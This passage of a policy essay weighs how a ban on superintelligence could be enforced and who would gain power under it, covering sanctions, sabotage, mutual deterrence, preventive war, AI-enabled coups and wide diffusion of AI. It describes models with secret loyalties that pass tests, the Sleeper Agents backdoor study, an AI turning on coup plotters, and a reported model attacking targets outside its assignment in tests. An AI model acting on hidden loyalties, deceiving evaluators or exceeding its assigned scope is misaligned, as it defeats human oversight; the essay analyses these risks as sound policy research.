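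Sanctions are a large part of the plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The coalition it proposes would also refuse visas and restrict exports of chips and the equipment and materials used to make them. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The authors think the United States and China could attract nearly everyone else, or hold back those that refused. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

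Sanctions may work too slowly to stop a violator in time. After the UN imposed sanctions on North Korea over its first nuclear test in 2006, North Korea carried out five more tests in the next 11 years. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement, but only nine years after the first UN measures. Russia kept fighting in Ukraine for years under heavy Western sanctions. The threat of sanctions is probably more useful than the sanctions themselves, since a government can weigh the expected losses before it decides to violate the ban.

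### Sabotage and strikes

Sabotage can be quicker, and if it stays secret, neither government has to respond in public. But it usually only delays a project. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis points out that AI developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. An attack on the hardware would probably damage only part of it before somebody switched it off. Even the Stuxnet worm likely affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected.

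Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but neither stopped. He admits this is a small sample, and players in a game may not behave like governments. A delay could still change the outcome. In the example above, governments that took 90 days to decide were 19 days too late, so a month's delay early in the run would have given them enough time.

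Military strikes can destroy the chips. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so even a country with a fairly weak air force can hit a data center. Replacing 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion at the draft treaty's price of $500,000 for 16, and might take years. But a strike works only against sites the attacker can find and reach, and a copy of the model may be saved somewhere else.

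Israel and the United States have shown that force can set back a nuclear program in a country without nuclear weapons. Force would probably work at least as well against a small state's AI project, since a data center is easier to damage than an enrichment plant under a mountain. A project in the United States or China would be harder to stop.

### Deterrence without a single enforcer

In the best-known plan for that case, each great power deters the others, so no enforcer stronger than both countries is needed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose this plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War expectation that any nuclear attack would lead to a devastating reply.

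If only one state had a superintelligence, it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. If it lost control of the system, its rivals could die along with its own citizens. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expect it to succeed. The authors think they also have the means, because advanced AI depends on large data centers that are hard to hide or protect. A state that expects its rivals to stop its project has less reason to start it.

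Rivals would follow an escalation ladder, starting with spying and covert sabotage. They could then move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating slowly gives the other side chances to back down. To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and his coauthors want governments to explain in advance which projects they would attack, to accept inspections, and to put data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

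Hendrycks and colleagues prefer MAIM to a voluntary moratorium. They argue that armed forces want the dangerous abilities a moratorium would rule out, and that each side would expect the other to cheat without verification and a threat of force. But MAIM is compatible with a ban, since governments could forbid superintelligence by treaty and rely on the same mutual threat to enforce it.

If MAIM worked, it would be a good counterexample to the claim that a ban is hard to enforce without concentrating power. Each side would only need to be able to break the other's equipment, so neither would need to be stronger or have a better AI. But power wouldn't be spread very widely, because a country that couldn't attack an American or Chinese data center would have no say in when others did.

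### The case against mutual sabotage

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with seven conditions they think made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious red line, the victim can see it coming, and it is clear who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive, and enough of them would reach their targets. Governments are unlikely to lose control of their warheads by accident, and both sides understand all of this.

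They think AI plainly fails four of these tests and are unsure about the other three. Progress comes in small steps, so a developer can advance without doing anything that seems to justify an attack (strategists call this salami slicing). Outsiders may not see the progress or may misjudge it. AI systems could also carry out attacks that nobody can trace, and few officials have accepted the logic of MAIM. The other three tests are uncertain because sabotage might fail, the ability to retaliate might not survive an AI-assisted attack, and developers might lose control of the AI.

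The point about tracing attacks seems weaker than the others. A government that wants to stop a forbidden training run needs to know who owns the data center, which is usually much easier to find out than who was behind a cyberattack. Deciding where to draw the red line is a serious problem, though. A commenter under the article, who appears to be a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggests drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. The commenter expects this to take months and to be both visible and possible to disrupt.

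Abecassis thinks this would be far too late. A company might use the same systems for ordinary programming one week and for an intelligence recursion the next, and the breakout time might be so short that the recursion would be over before a foreign government recognized it. Inspections could help, but he thinks *Superintelligence Strategy* makes a circular argument for getting them. It relies on the threat of attack to get inspections, but that threat is hard to make convincing without the information inspections would provide.

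He also distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that the consequences of success would be too severe. Since sabotage mostly causes delay, MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment, which is more likely to start a war. Abecassis wants red lines much earlier, around chip factories and large concentrations of chips. Seven months later, he and three others co-wrote the draft treaty, which sets red lines at those points.

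The threat may not be believable in any case. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader considering an attack on an American data center would have to take that seriously, and might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. The United States could also reject MAIM by protecting its data centers and promising massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missiles could stop them, and the arrangement would be dangerously unstable.

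Wildeford and Delaney drew partly on an earlier commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute. Mazarr later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat isn't credible, because an attacker might have to hit hundreds of targets and no particular advance in AI would clearly justify doing so. He would rather the two countries restrain themselves, reassure each other and become harder to hurt.

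Defenders of MAIM answer that the fear behind it will exist whether or not anyone likes the plan. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that no great power could trust a rival's promise to use a superintelligence peacefully. That distrust is a good reason to expect governments to consider sabotage, but it doesn't mean the sabotage would work.

The two sides also view theft differently. Another reply to Wildeford and Delaney treats stealing a model as a form of MAIM, because it narrows the gap between rivals and leaves neither able to dominate. This makes sense if the main danger is that one country will dominate the other, but if the danger is that nobody can control the system, theft leaves two countries with a system that neither should have.

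A ban could fix some of these problems. If governments agreed on a compute limit and put all large clusters in declared sites, the red line would be numerical, and an attacker would have fewer places to hit. MAIM's defenders have suggested that countries might agree to keep their chips in a few large centers for this reason. But an American president or a Chinese leader would still have to believe that the other was willing to attack a nuclear-armed country.

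### Preventive war between nuclear powers

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects its position to worsen if it waits. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines whether AGI could tempt a state to attack, either to secure its own lead or to take away a rival's. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, summarizes the answer in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, as yes, war becomes more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining what AI might do could make an attack more likely, while keeping quiet would leave leaders unprepared.

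Rendall and his coauthors give several reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end the other side's program. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking a nuclear war over something that looks like harmless computing. But the United States accepted that risk in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and his coauthors think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves.

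Any ban that relies on force has a timing problem. Early in a training run, there is plenty of time to act but little evidence that the project is dangerous enough to justify attacking a nuclear power. By the time the evidence is strong, there may be only days left. The draft treaty's presumption against unauthorized runs would help with the evidence, but an attack would still risk nuclear war, and a president might reasonably decide that stopping a training run slightly over the limit was not worth that risk.

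A war could also begin by mistake. AI can't be counted like missiles or planes, so each side may overestimate its own position. Secret cyberattacks make this worse, because a government could enter a crisis without knowing its systems were compromised. Rendall and colleagues add that competition over AI would increase the danger of war over Taiwan and its chip factories.

According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but it could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a vague or distant danger.

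Rendall and his coauthors also draw on *The Manhattan Trap*, in which Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the race ends. The same reasoning applies to cheating on a ban, since the more power a government could gain by cheating, the more dangerous it is to be caught. This gives two governments a reason to prefer the ban, but it doesn't give either of them a safe way to enforce it on the other.

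A different approach is to reduce the advantage of reaching AGI first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States become resilient enough that a rival who reached AGI first couldn't decisively harm it. The idea comes from the Cold War, when changes in strategy made the nuclear rivalry more stable. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to race or to start a war. Resilience would help against a rival with somewhat better AI, but it would be little protection against a superintelligence that nobody could control.

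So among nuclear powers, a ban has to depend mainly on each government wanting it.

### Whether self-interest is enough

The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that governments will want the ban once they understand the danger. It says that even North Korea, which broke international rules to get nuclear weapons, has not used them, because its leaders don't want to die. It argues that people who expect countries to cheat are imagining leaders who see a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone dies. The website says the true odds are far worse, and that a leader who knew this would be as unwilling to build a superintelligence as to start a nuclear war.

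A simple calculation shows how much depends on those odds. Let *W* be what a leader expects to gain from a superintelligence that stays under control, and suppose the leader considers extinction ten times as bad as *W* is good. If the chance of extinction is *q*, the expected gain from building it is

*G* = (1 − *q*)*W* − 10*qW*

At a 5 percent chance of extinction, *G* is 0.45*W*, so the leader goes ahead. At 10 percent it is −0.1*W*, so the leader holds back. The break-even point is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. According to the draft treaty, many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. That is so close to the break-even point that a leader who cared more about winning, or who trusted the engineers a little more, would go ahead instead of holding back.

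A leader who only partly believes the AI is dangerous is still easier to deter than one who sees no danger. Under the earlier deterrence rule, a leader gives up when the chance of getting caught reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss *L* equals *W*, that threshold is 50 percent for a leader who sees no danger and 31 percent for one who sees a 5 percent danger.

The calculation also assumes that nobody else will build the system. A leader who expects a rival to build it faces the risk of extinction either way, and may decide that it is better to be first. Self-interest therefore supports a ban only if each government is fairly confident that the others will comply, so even two governments terrified of superintelligence would need inspectors.

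According to the website, if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all thought their survival depended on the ban, and said clearly that they would defend themselves, even a leader who doesn't believe in the danger probably wouldn't want to test them. The website recommends that they do everything possible to make this clear in advance, and use military force only if a country insists on going ahead. This seems right if the skeptic governs a small country, because the coalition could cut off its chips and trade, and bomb its data centers without risking nuclear retaliation.

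Enforcement by the great powers doesn't work if one of them is governed by someone who doubts that a ban is needed. Rendall and his coauthors observe that the Trump administration has said it intends to achieve global AI dominance, but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers wanted. They don't think China is clearly racing toward superintelligence, though it might feel compelled to if Americans keep talking about a race. At present, the United States has the most power to enforce a ban but may also be the hardest country to convince that it needs one.

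Persuasion could change that, but it carries the risk that Clark describes. A leader convinced that superintelligence is powerful, but not that it is uncontrollable, has more reason to build it and to attack a rival who might. The belief would also have to outlast the leader who holds it, since a 20-year ban would span five American presidential elections.

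## Who gains power under a ban and without one

The danger of concentrated power counts against a ban only if the alternatives are better. Without a ban, whoever first controlled a superintelligence might become far more powerful than any inspector. Some critics of bans would rather spread AI so widely that nobody gets far ahead, though that has its own dangers.

Who would gain from a ban depends on who enforced it. The most plausible enforcers are a single leading state, the United States and China together, or a company with government backing. (An AI is another possibility, with the drawbacks of Goertzel's Nanny.)

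### One leading state

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known case for American primacy in 2024. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence first and then use their lead to impose safety rules on everyone else. This would amount to a ban that the United States and its allies enforce on others but are exempt from themselves.

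His example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but he estimates that the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create a similar gap, because billions of automated scientists could do decades of military research in that time. He expects the advantage to overcome even nuclear weapons, for example by finding hidden submarines or by building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

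Aschenbrenner also wants the lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it still controlled its systems, but a country two months ahead could not. He doubts that a treaty would hold, because taking superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also make a government want to win the race. The nuclear treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. A country that cheated on an AI treaty might gain a decisive advantage within months.

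Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China and other rivals a deal once an American victory is certain. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept American rules on safety and nonproliferation.

The rivals would lose the chance to build a superintelligence and, if Aschenbrenner is right about nuclear weapons, their best protection against attack. No other country could then hold the United States to its promise. Rendall and colleagues mention the hope that AGI might help governments make binding commitments, but China would have to trust the method before it gave up its own program. Aschenbrenner expects rivals to have a strong incentive to sabotage the American project before it succeeds.

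The race Aschenbrenner recommends could end with China, rather than the United States, enforcing a ban. He warns that China could steal the key algorithms and build data centers faster, since in ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The race could also end without a dominant enforcer. Rendall and his coauthors cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear states could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. If he is right, the leader could not safely force a ban on a nuclear rival.

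An American victory could also threaten Americans. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), point out that a government racing to build a superintelligence would do so secretly and without public input. They think the resulting distribution of power is unlikely to preserve liberal democracy, which the race is supposed to protect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system overrides every existing political and military authority.

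A coalition of democracies might be safer than a single democracy. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* argues that each member would fear losing its power to the others and would therefore demand checks and balances. (Forethought is a research nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI.) Members would have some leverage at first. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the chipmaking machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. But a coalition that had a superintelligence might soon be able to make such machines without Dutch help, so members would need to agree on the checks before the superintelligence was built.

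### Two great powers

The draft treaty described earlier, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would be much less one-sided. Neither the United States nor China could legally build a superintelligence, and the paper acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI. The two countries would start as the only members of the council that governs the treaty. The paper's reasons are that these countries matter most for AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly. The paper expects the council to admit other powerful states later.

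The American and Chinese governments would keep advantages that others lost. They could change the compute limits after the treaty took effect, and companies in their countries own most of the relevant hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China. Existing models would remain legal, and a country with more chips can run more copies of them. A freeze on training would therefore preserve much of today's inequality, although it would stop the gap in ability from growing.

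Formally, the treaty's limits would apply to both governments, and most of its exceptions are for particular uses rather than particular countries. But the lighter checks at military sites would help the great powers most, because they have the most computing power to hide there.

The United States and China would watch each other for cheating, but neither would have much reason to defend a third country. Suppose India wanted to train a model for its hospitals that exceeded the limit. Washington and Beijing could refuse permission while approving similar projects of their own. Proposed safeguards against such abuses include narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control, but India would have little say unless it joined the council.

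Two rival states may need less force to maintain a ban than a single dominant state would. *The Manhattan Trap* models the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In its example, each government gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these payoffs, even rough inspections would provide enough trust, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that the treaty would probably need little enforcement.

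The result depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If that value is *W* instead of 2, the required trust is 1/(11 − *W*). It rises to 50 percent when *W* is 9, and when *W* is more than 10, no amount of trust is enough. Aschenbrenner plainly thinks winning is worth a great deal, so *The Manhattan Trap* describes a different game from the one he describes. The model also leaves out companies and smaller groups, which the two governments would still have to police.

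### A company with government backing

Aschenbrenner expected the U.S. government to take charge of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the leading AI companies will more or less voluntarily merge their work into a national effort. The companies might become defense contractors, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended something similar, a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

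If such a project also enforced a ban, the companies in it would keep their best models, their researchers and the legal right to continue, while everyone else would have to stop. Aschenbrenner expects the companies to develop civilian products once the initial danger has passed, so an exemption for national security could later give them a large commercial advantage.

He prefers this to leaving superintelligence with private companies, whose chief executives he thinks could "literally coup the US government". He also notes that special governance arrangements at AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He is apparently referring to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. A government has courts, a legislature and generals who can refuse illegal orders. He says the American military could already seize power, but those institutions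 have kept it from doing so.

This is a good argument about today's military, but his other essay undermines it by warning that a dictator with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would no longer have to fear coups or rebellions. The same would be true of an American president with such robots. Generals who refuse illegal orders protect the public only as long as a president needs generals. After that, the robots themselves would have to refuse illegal orders, or several officials would have to approve each use.

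Merging the companies has some advantages. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* argues that fewer independent projects would mean fewer chances for misuse or loss of control. *AI centralization and the one ring* mostly warns about a single project, but concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate when development is decentralized. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively concludes that centralization is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power.

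A government could get some of the safety benefits without a merger by licensing several companies, holding them to the same rules and letting them compete. The companies could then check each other's claims, and no president would depend on a single supplier. This would work as regulation but not as a complete ban, because the licensed companies would still be building what everyone else had to give up.

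### Selective access in 2026

Companies already decide who may use their most dangerous systems. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking ability, the first of its models to get that rating. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI announced that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company plans to widen access through a program called Daybreak. Anthropic had already limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organizations.

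The restrictions have a sensible purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, in a simulated network. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs without being asked to. Giving such a model to trusted defenders first lets them fix weaknesses before criminals find them.

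But a company that chooses who gets access also chooses who can protect themselves first. A large bank with access can repair its software while a small hospital without it waits. Foreign governments may worry more about what American agencies could do with the same tool. OpenAI can cut off a customer who misuses Astra, but only after noticing the misuse, and the people at risk have no say in who gets access.

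These programs are evidence that unequal access can arise without a ban, but not that anyone has abused it. A ban might help by giving the decisions to a public body that a court could overrule, but it could also make the inequality last longer. Under the Sanders bill's freeze, companies would keep the files of their unreleased models unless the new department ordered the files destroyed. Since nobody could legally train a competing model, anyone who obtained such a file, or an exemption to use it, might stay ahead for years.

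### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how a small group might take over a country. It starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many people. In August 1991, for example, hard-line Soviet officials tried to take control in Moscow, but special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a plotter would need far fewer people to cooperate.

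A head of state might concentrate power openly, by replacing soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey one person. Each replacement could look like an ordinary way to save money, and by the time the leader gave an illegal order, there might be nobody left to refuse it.

A plotter inside an AI company might instead give a model a secret loyalty. The model would behave normally in tests but act on that loyalty when it had the opportunity. If companies used that model to help build the next one, it could pass the loyalty on. An army that bought the new model might then install it in its weapons without knowing about the loyalty.

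Hidden behavior of this kind is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. This behavior is much simpler than secretly serving a plotter through several generations of models, but the result shows that good behavior in testing is weak evidence of loyalty.

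Davidson and his coauthors also worry that the leaders of an AI project could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's, and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons, persuade officials and break into government networks. The 2026 programs fall far short of this, since many organizations have access and none of the models could run a coup alone. But the programs let a few companies decide who gets access, which could become much more valuable.

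The paper recommends that developers forbid their models to help with coups, let outside auditors look for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities among several independent groups. Armed forces could buy AI from more than one company, so that no single corrupted model could control everything.

A coup that people carry out with AI might also let the AI take over. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, while losing most of the people who could have controlled it. If the AI had its own goals, it could betray the plotters then.

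Rapid AI progress would make all of this harder to stop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list takeover by humans among the main dangers of such progress. If the last century's events had happened ten times as fast, they write, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond. Courts and legislatures would still work at human speed while AI changed what a president or chief executive could do.

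A successful ban on superintelligence would prevent the most extreme form of exclusive access but leave other routes to a coup open. A system can control a police drone or watch dissidents without being superintelligent, and much of the danger Davidson and his coauthors describe could come from AI below the ban's limit. Governments would still need rules about whom their AI systems obey.

### Whether ten people could control a superintelligence

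The paper proposing the draft treaty admits that an authoritarian government could misuse parts of the plan, including the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers. It considers the present course much more dangerous. It expects a private company to build the first superintelligence, possibly with help from government agencies and with little public oversight. If that system were aligned, the paper expects "perhaps 1-10 individuals" to control it.

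Ten is a rough guess, but it isn't absurd. A chief executive and a few directors can make a company's most important decisions, and if an AI did the research, they might not need the engineers' consent. At first, though, they would depend on many other people. A power company could disconnect the data center, and police could enter the building. The ten would have real control only once their AI could protect itself from everyone else.

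The claim about ten people also assumes that somebody would control the system. The treaty's authors doubt this because they believe developers are not on track to align a superintelligence before building one. On their view, most likely nobody would control it, so the claim is aimed mainly at readers who are more optimistic about alignment than they are.

A system that escapes human control can't also be one that a small group uses to seize permanent power, but the two dangers together make a stronger case for a ban than either would alone. Suppose, for illustration, that someone sees a 10 percent chance of the system escaping control and, if it doesn't, a 20 percent chance of a small group using it to seize permanent power. The total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 percent. A ban would be safer if the risk that it led to tyranny, plus the risk of disaster if it failed, came to less than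 28 percent.

The ten would also need a long lead over every other project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which progress becomes so rapid that the first project to build AGI can decide what happens next. The project might block its competitors by sabotage, persuasion or force, or it could choose to publish its model or hand it to elected leaders. The likelihood of this scenario depends on how fast progress becomes and how much of it happens inside one project.

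A lead matters more when progress is faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into less than ten years. At ten times the usual rate, a two- or three-year lead would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, about the gap Aschenbrenner describes in the Gulf War. A three-month lead would equal two and a half years of ordinary progress. That would be a serious advantage, but armies have beaten opponents whose equipment was two or three years newer.

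No company currently seems to have a lead of years. In early September 2026, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, scored GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 equal first on its index. The two models had come out within days of each other. Anthropic moved ahead later that month with Claude Opus 5.5. A company could be keeping a much better model to itself, and public scores wouldn't show it. Automated research might turn a small lead into a large one, but spies could also narrow the gap.

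If four companies stayed close in capability, with ten people in charge of each, 40 people would control the world's most powerful systems. That is still alarmingly few, but they could check one another to some extent, and a government could play them off against each other. The draft treaty's figure reasonably describes the worst case, in which a single project gets far ahead with a system that obeys its owners, but it is much less convincing as a forecast.

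### The case for spreading AI widely

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, thinks restrictions would cause the concentration of power that people fear. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to proposals for licensing advanced models, he argued that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm, and that the only way to come close is to keep the model from the public.

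Companies that train the models and governments that regulate them would still have full access. If AI is as powerful as supporters of licensing believe, these insiders would gain an enormous advantage over everyone else. People who want power would then try to join them, and the gap would grow. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and keep development open, so that many more people could study the models, find their flaws and build defenses.

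Howard's argument is strong against licensing, which lets the license holder keep the model, but weaker against a complete ban. According to the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, its proposed treaties would forbid governments as well as companies from building superintelligence, so insiders would have none to keep. But they would still have the best existing models and most of the chips, and his objection applies to those.

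Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to make attacks harder so that people have less need for a powerful protector. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he called this approach d/acc, where "d" stands mainly for defensive, decentralized and democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He would speed up the development of technologies such as vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, software that engineers can prove correct, and tools that help people recognize false information. He gives the example of Switzerland, where mountains made defense easier and helped local self-government survive.

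Buterin does not claim that defensive technologies would remove every risk from AI. He put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10 percent, and he later proposed an emergency brake on AI chips that would require signatures from several bodies. The defensive technologies he favors could also make a ban easier to enforce. If better vaccines and safer software made fewer violations catastrophic, the enforcer would need to watch fewer people.

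An older proposal would spread the AI itself among different owners. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, proposes releasing many AGIs at the same time and relying on them to trade with one another and keep one another in check. The paper describes civilization as an existing superintelligence made up of people, companies and machines, which is relatively safe because they have different goals and no single one is in charge. It argues that looking for the perfect goals to give one dominant AI is a mistake, just as looking for the perfect king was.

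They apply the same principle to surveillance, proposing an automated network that reveals information to humans only when it detects an agreed sign of danger. They prefer this to a government watching everyone, or everyone watching everyone else. ThinThread, an early program at the US National Security Agency, encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause. The agency canceled it shortly before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and eventually used a similar system without those protections. The case shows that the technique can work and that a government can remove the protections.

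Surveillance alone would not be enough to defend against the most advanced weapons, so Peterson and colleagues describe a network of machines that watch one another and take immediate physical action against any that misbehave. They say this network would have an effective monopoly of force, so their plan does not really avoid a dominant enforcer. They would divide control of the network among many parties and publish its design. They admit that one side might finish its part early and attack before the others were ready, and they have no simple answer to this.

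Their plan works best if AI improves gradually, but they agree with Bostrom that a sudden jump is more likely. For that case, they argue that anyone able to give the first AGI safe goals could instead use it to supply many people with AGIs. That may be technically true, but the first owner would have to give up an enormous advantage. A law or treaty could require this, but it would again need an enforcer.

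### When attack is cheaper than defense

Critics of wide diffusion think some attacks will always be cheaper than the defenses against them. The draft treaty gives biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defense eventually wins, these critics expect a dangerous period in which attackers have new abilities and defenders haven't caught up. They also think a superintelligence might invent new weapons, at least one of which would be too hard to defend against.

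COVID-19 shows how large the gap can be. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Britain became the first country to approve a fully tested vaccine on 2 December, 326 days later. That was the fastest vaccine development in history, but by then the virus had killed more than a million people. Defenders have to protect billions of people against a single successful release.

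The outlook for software is more encouraging because developers can copy a repair to every computer at almost no cost. Peterson and her coauthors say engineers have known most of the techniques for building secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. They mention seL4, a small operating-system core, as the only software to have withstood a full-scale test attack. But trillions of dollars' worth of software already rests on weaker foundations, and companies are slow to replace it. Attackers who adopt new AI tools immediately could therefore have an advantage for years, even if good defenses exist. Insurers at Lloyd's have estimated that a cyberattack on the American power grid could do as much as $1 trillion in damage.

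Diffusion does not currently give everyone the best AI. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5, which the public cannot download, at 58 in September 2026. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best downloadable models were about three months behind on average. The gap can vary by skill and may have changed since.

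A lag like this gives defenders some time. If a company lets them use a powerful hacking model three months before criminals can download a similar one, they have three months to repair the most important software. That helps a large technology company but is probably too short for a hospital with old equipment. It is much too short to vaccinate the world against a new virus, so the case for keeping some models closed seems strong for biological dangers.

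Downloadable models also spread power less than Howard's argument suggests. Someone with a single chip can run one copy slowly, while a company with a million chips can run a vast number of copies at once. If AI workers become as useful as human ones, the owners of the data centers will still dominate. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping access to the best models open to many parties. Providers could sell that access without publishing the model files, which would let them block a customer who turned out to be planning an attack.

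Another reason for caution is that nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a government can repeal a ban. Repeal would be harder if the enforcer had become too powerful to resist, so a reversible ban needs elections, courts and rival governments that can still act against the enforcer. The options compare roughly as follows.

| Option | Concentration of power | Risk of misuse by others | Reversibility |
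|---|---|---|---|
| American primacy | Extreme if the lead is decisive | Low if the leader can stop everyone else | Very low once rivals can't resist |
| U.S.–China ban | High, but divided between rivals | Low to moderate; existing models remain | Fairly high while both governments can withdraw |
| Government-backed company with an exemption | Very high within one country | Low unless someone steals its models | Moderate at first, then low if AI replaces soldiers and officials |
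| No ban, one company far ahead | Extreme if its system obeys its owners | Depends on what the company releases | Very low |
| No ban, several companies close together | High, but the companies can check one another | Moderate to high | Moderate while no company pulls ahead |
| Shared access to closed models | Moderate; providers and chip owners keep an advantage | Moderate; providers can block users | High |
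| Downloadable models for everyone | Lowest, though chip owners keep an advantage | Highest, especially for biological weapons | Very low; nobody can recall the files |

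## Sharing control through a committee

Members of a committee could share the power to enforce a ban, or control of an advanced AI, so that no single state, company or person held it alone. They might control information, money or the digital keys that let computers run, or they might hold a veto. Researchers and campaigners have designed several such committees, most of which would own or build powerful AI rather than just prevent it.

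Many of these designs use some version of a *k-of-n rule*, under which at least *k* of *n* members must approve an action. A unanimous jury is 12-of-12, and a three-judge court that decides by majority is 2-of-3. Such a rule also lets any *n* − *k* + 1 members block an action by refusing to approve it.

### Committees that enforce a ban

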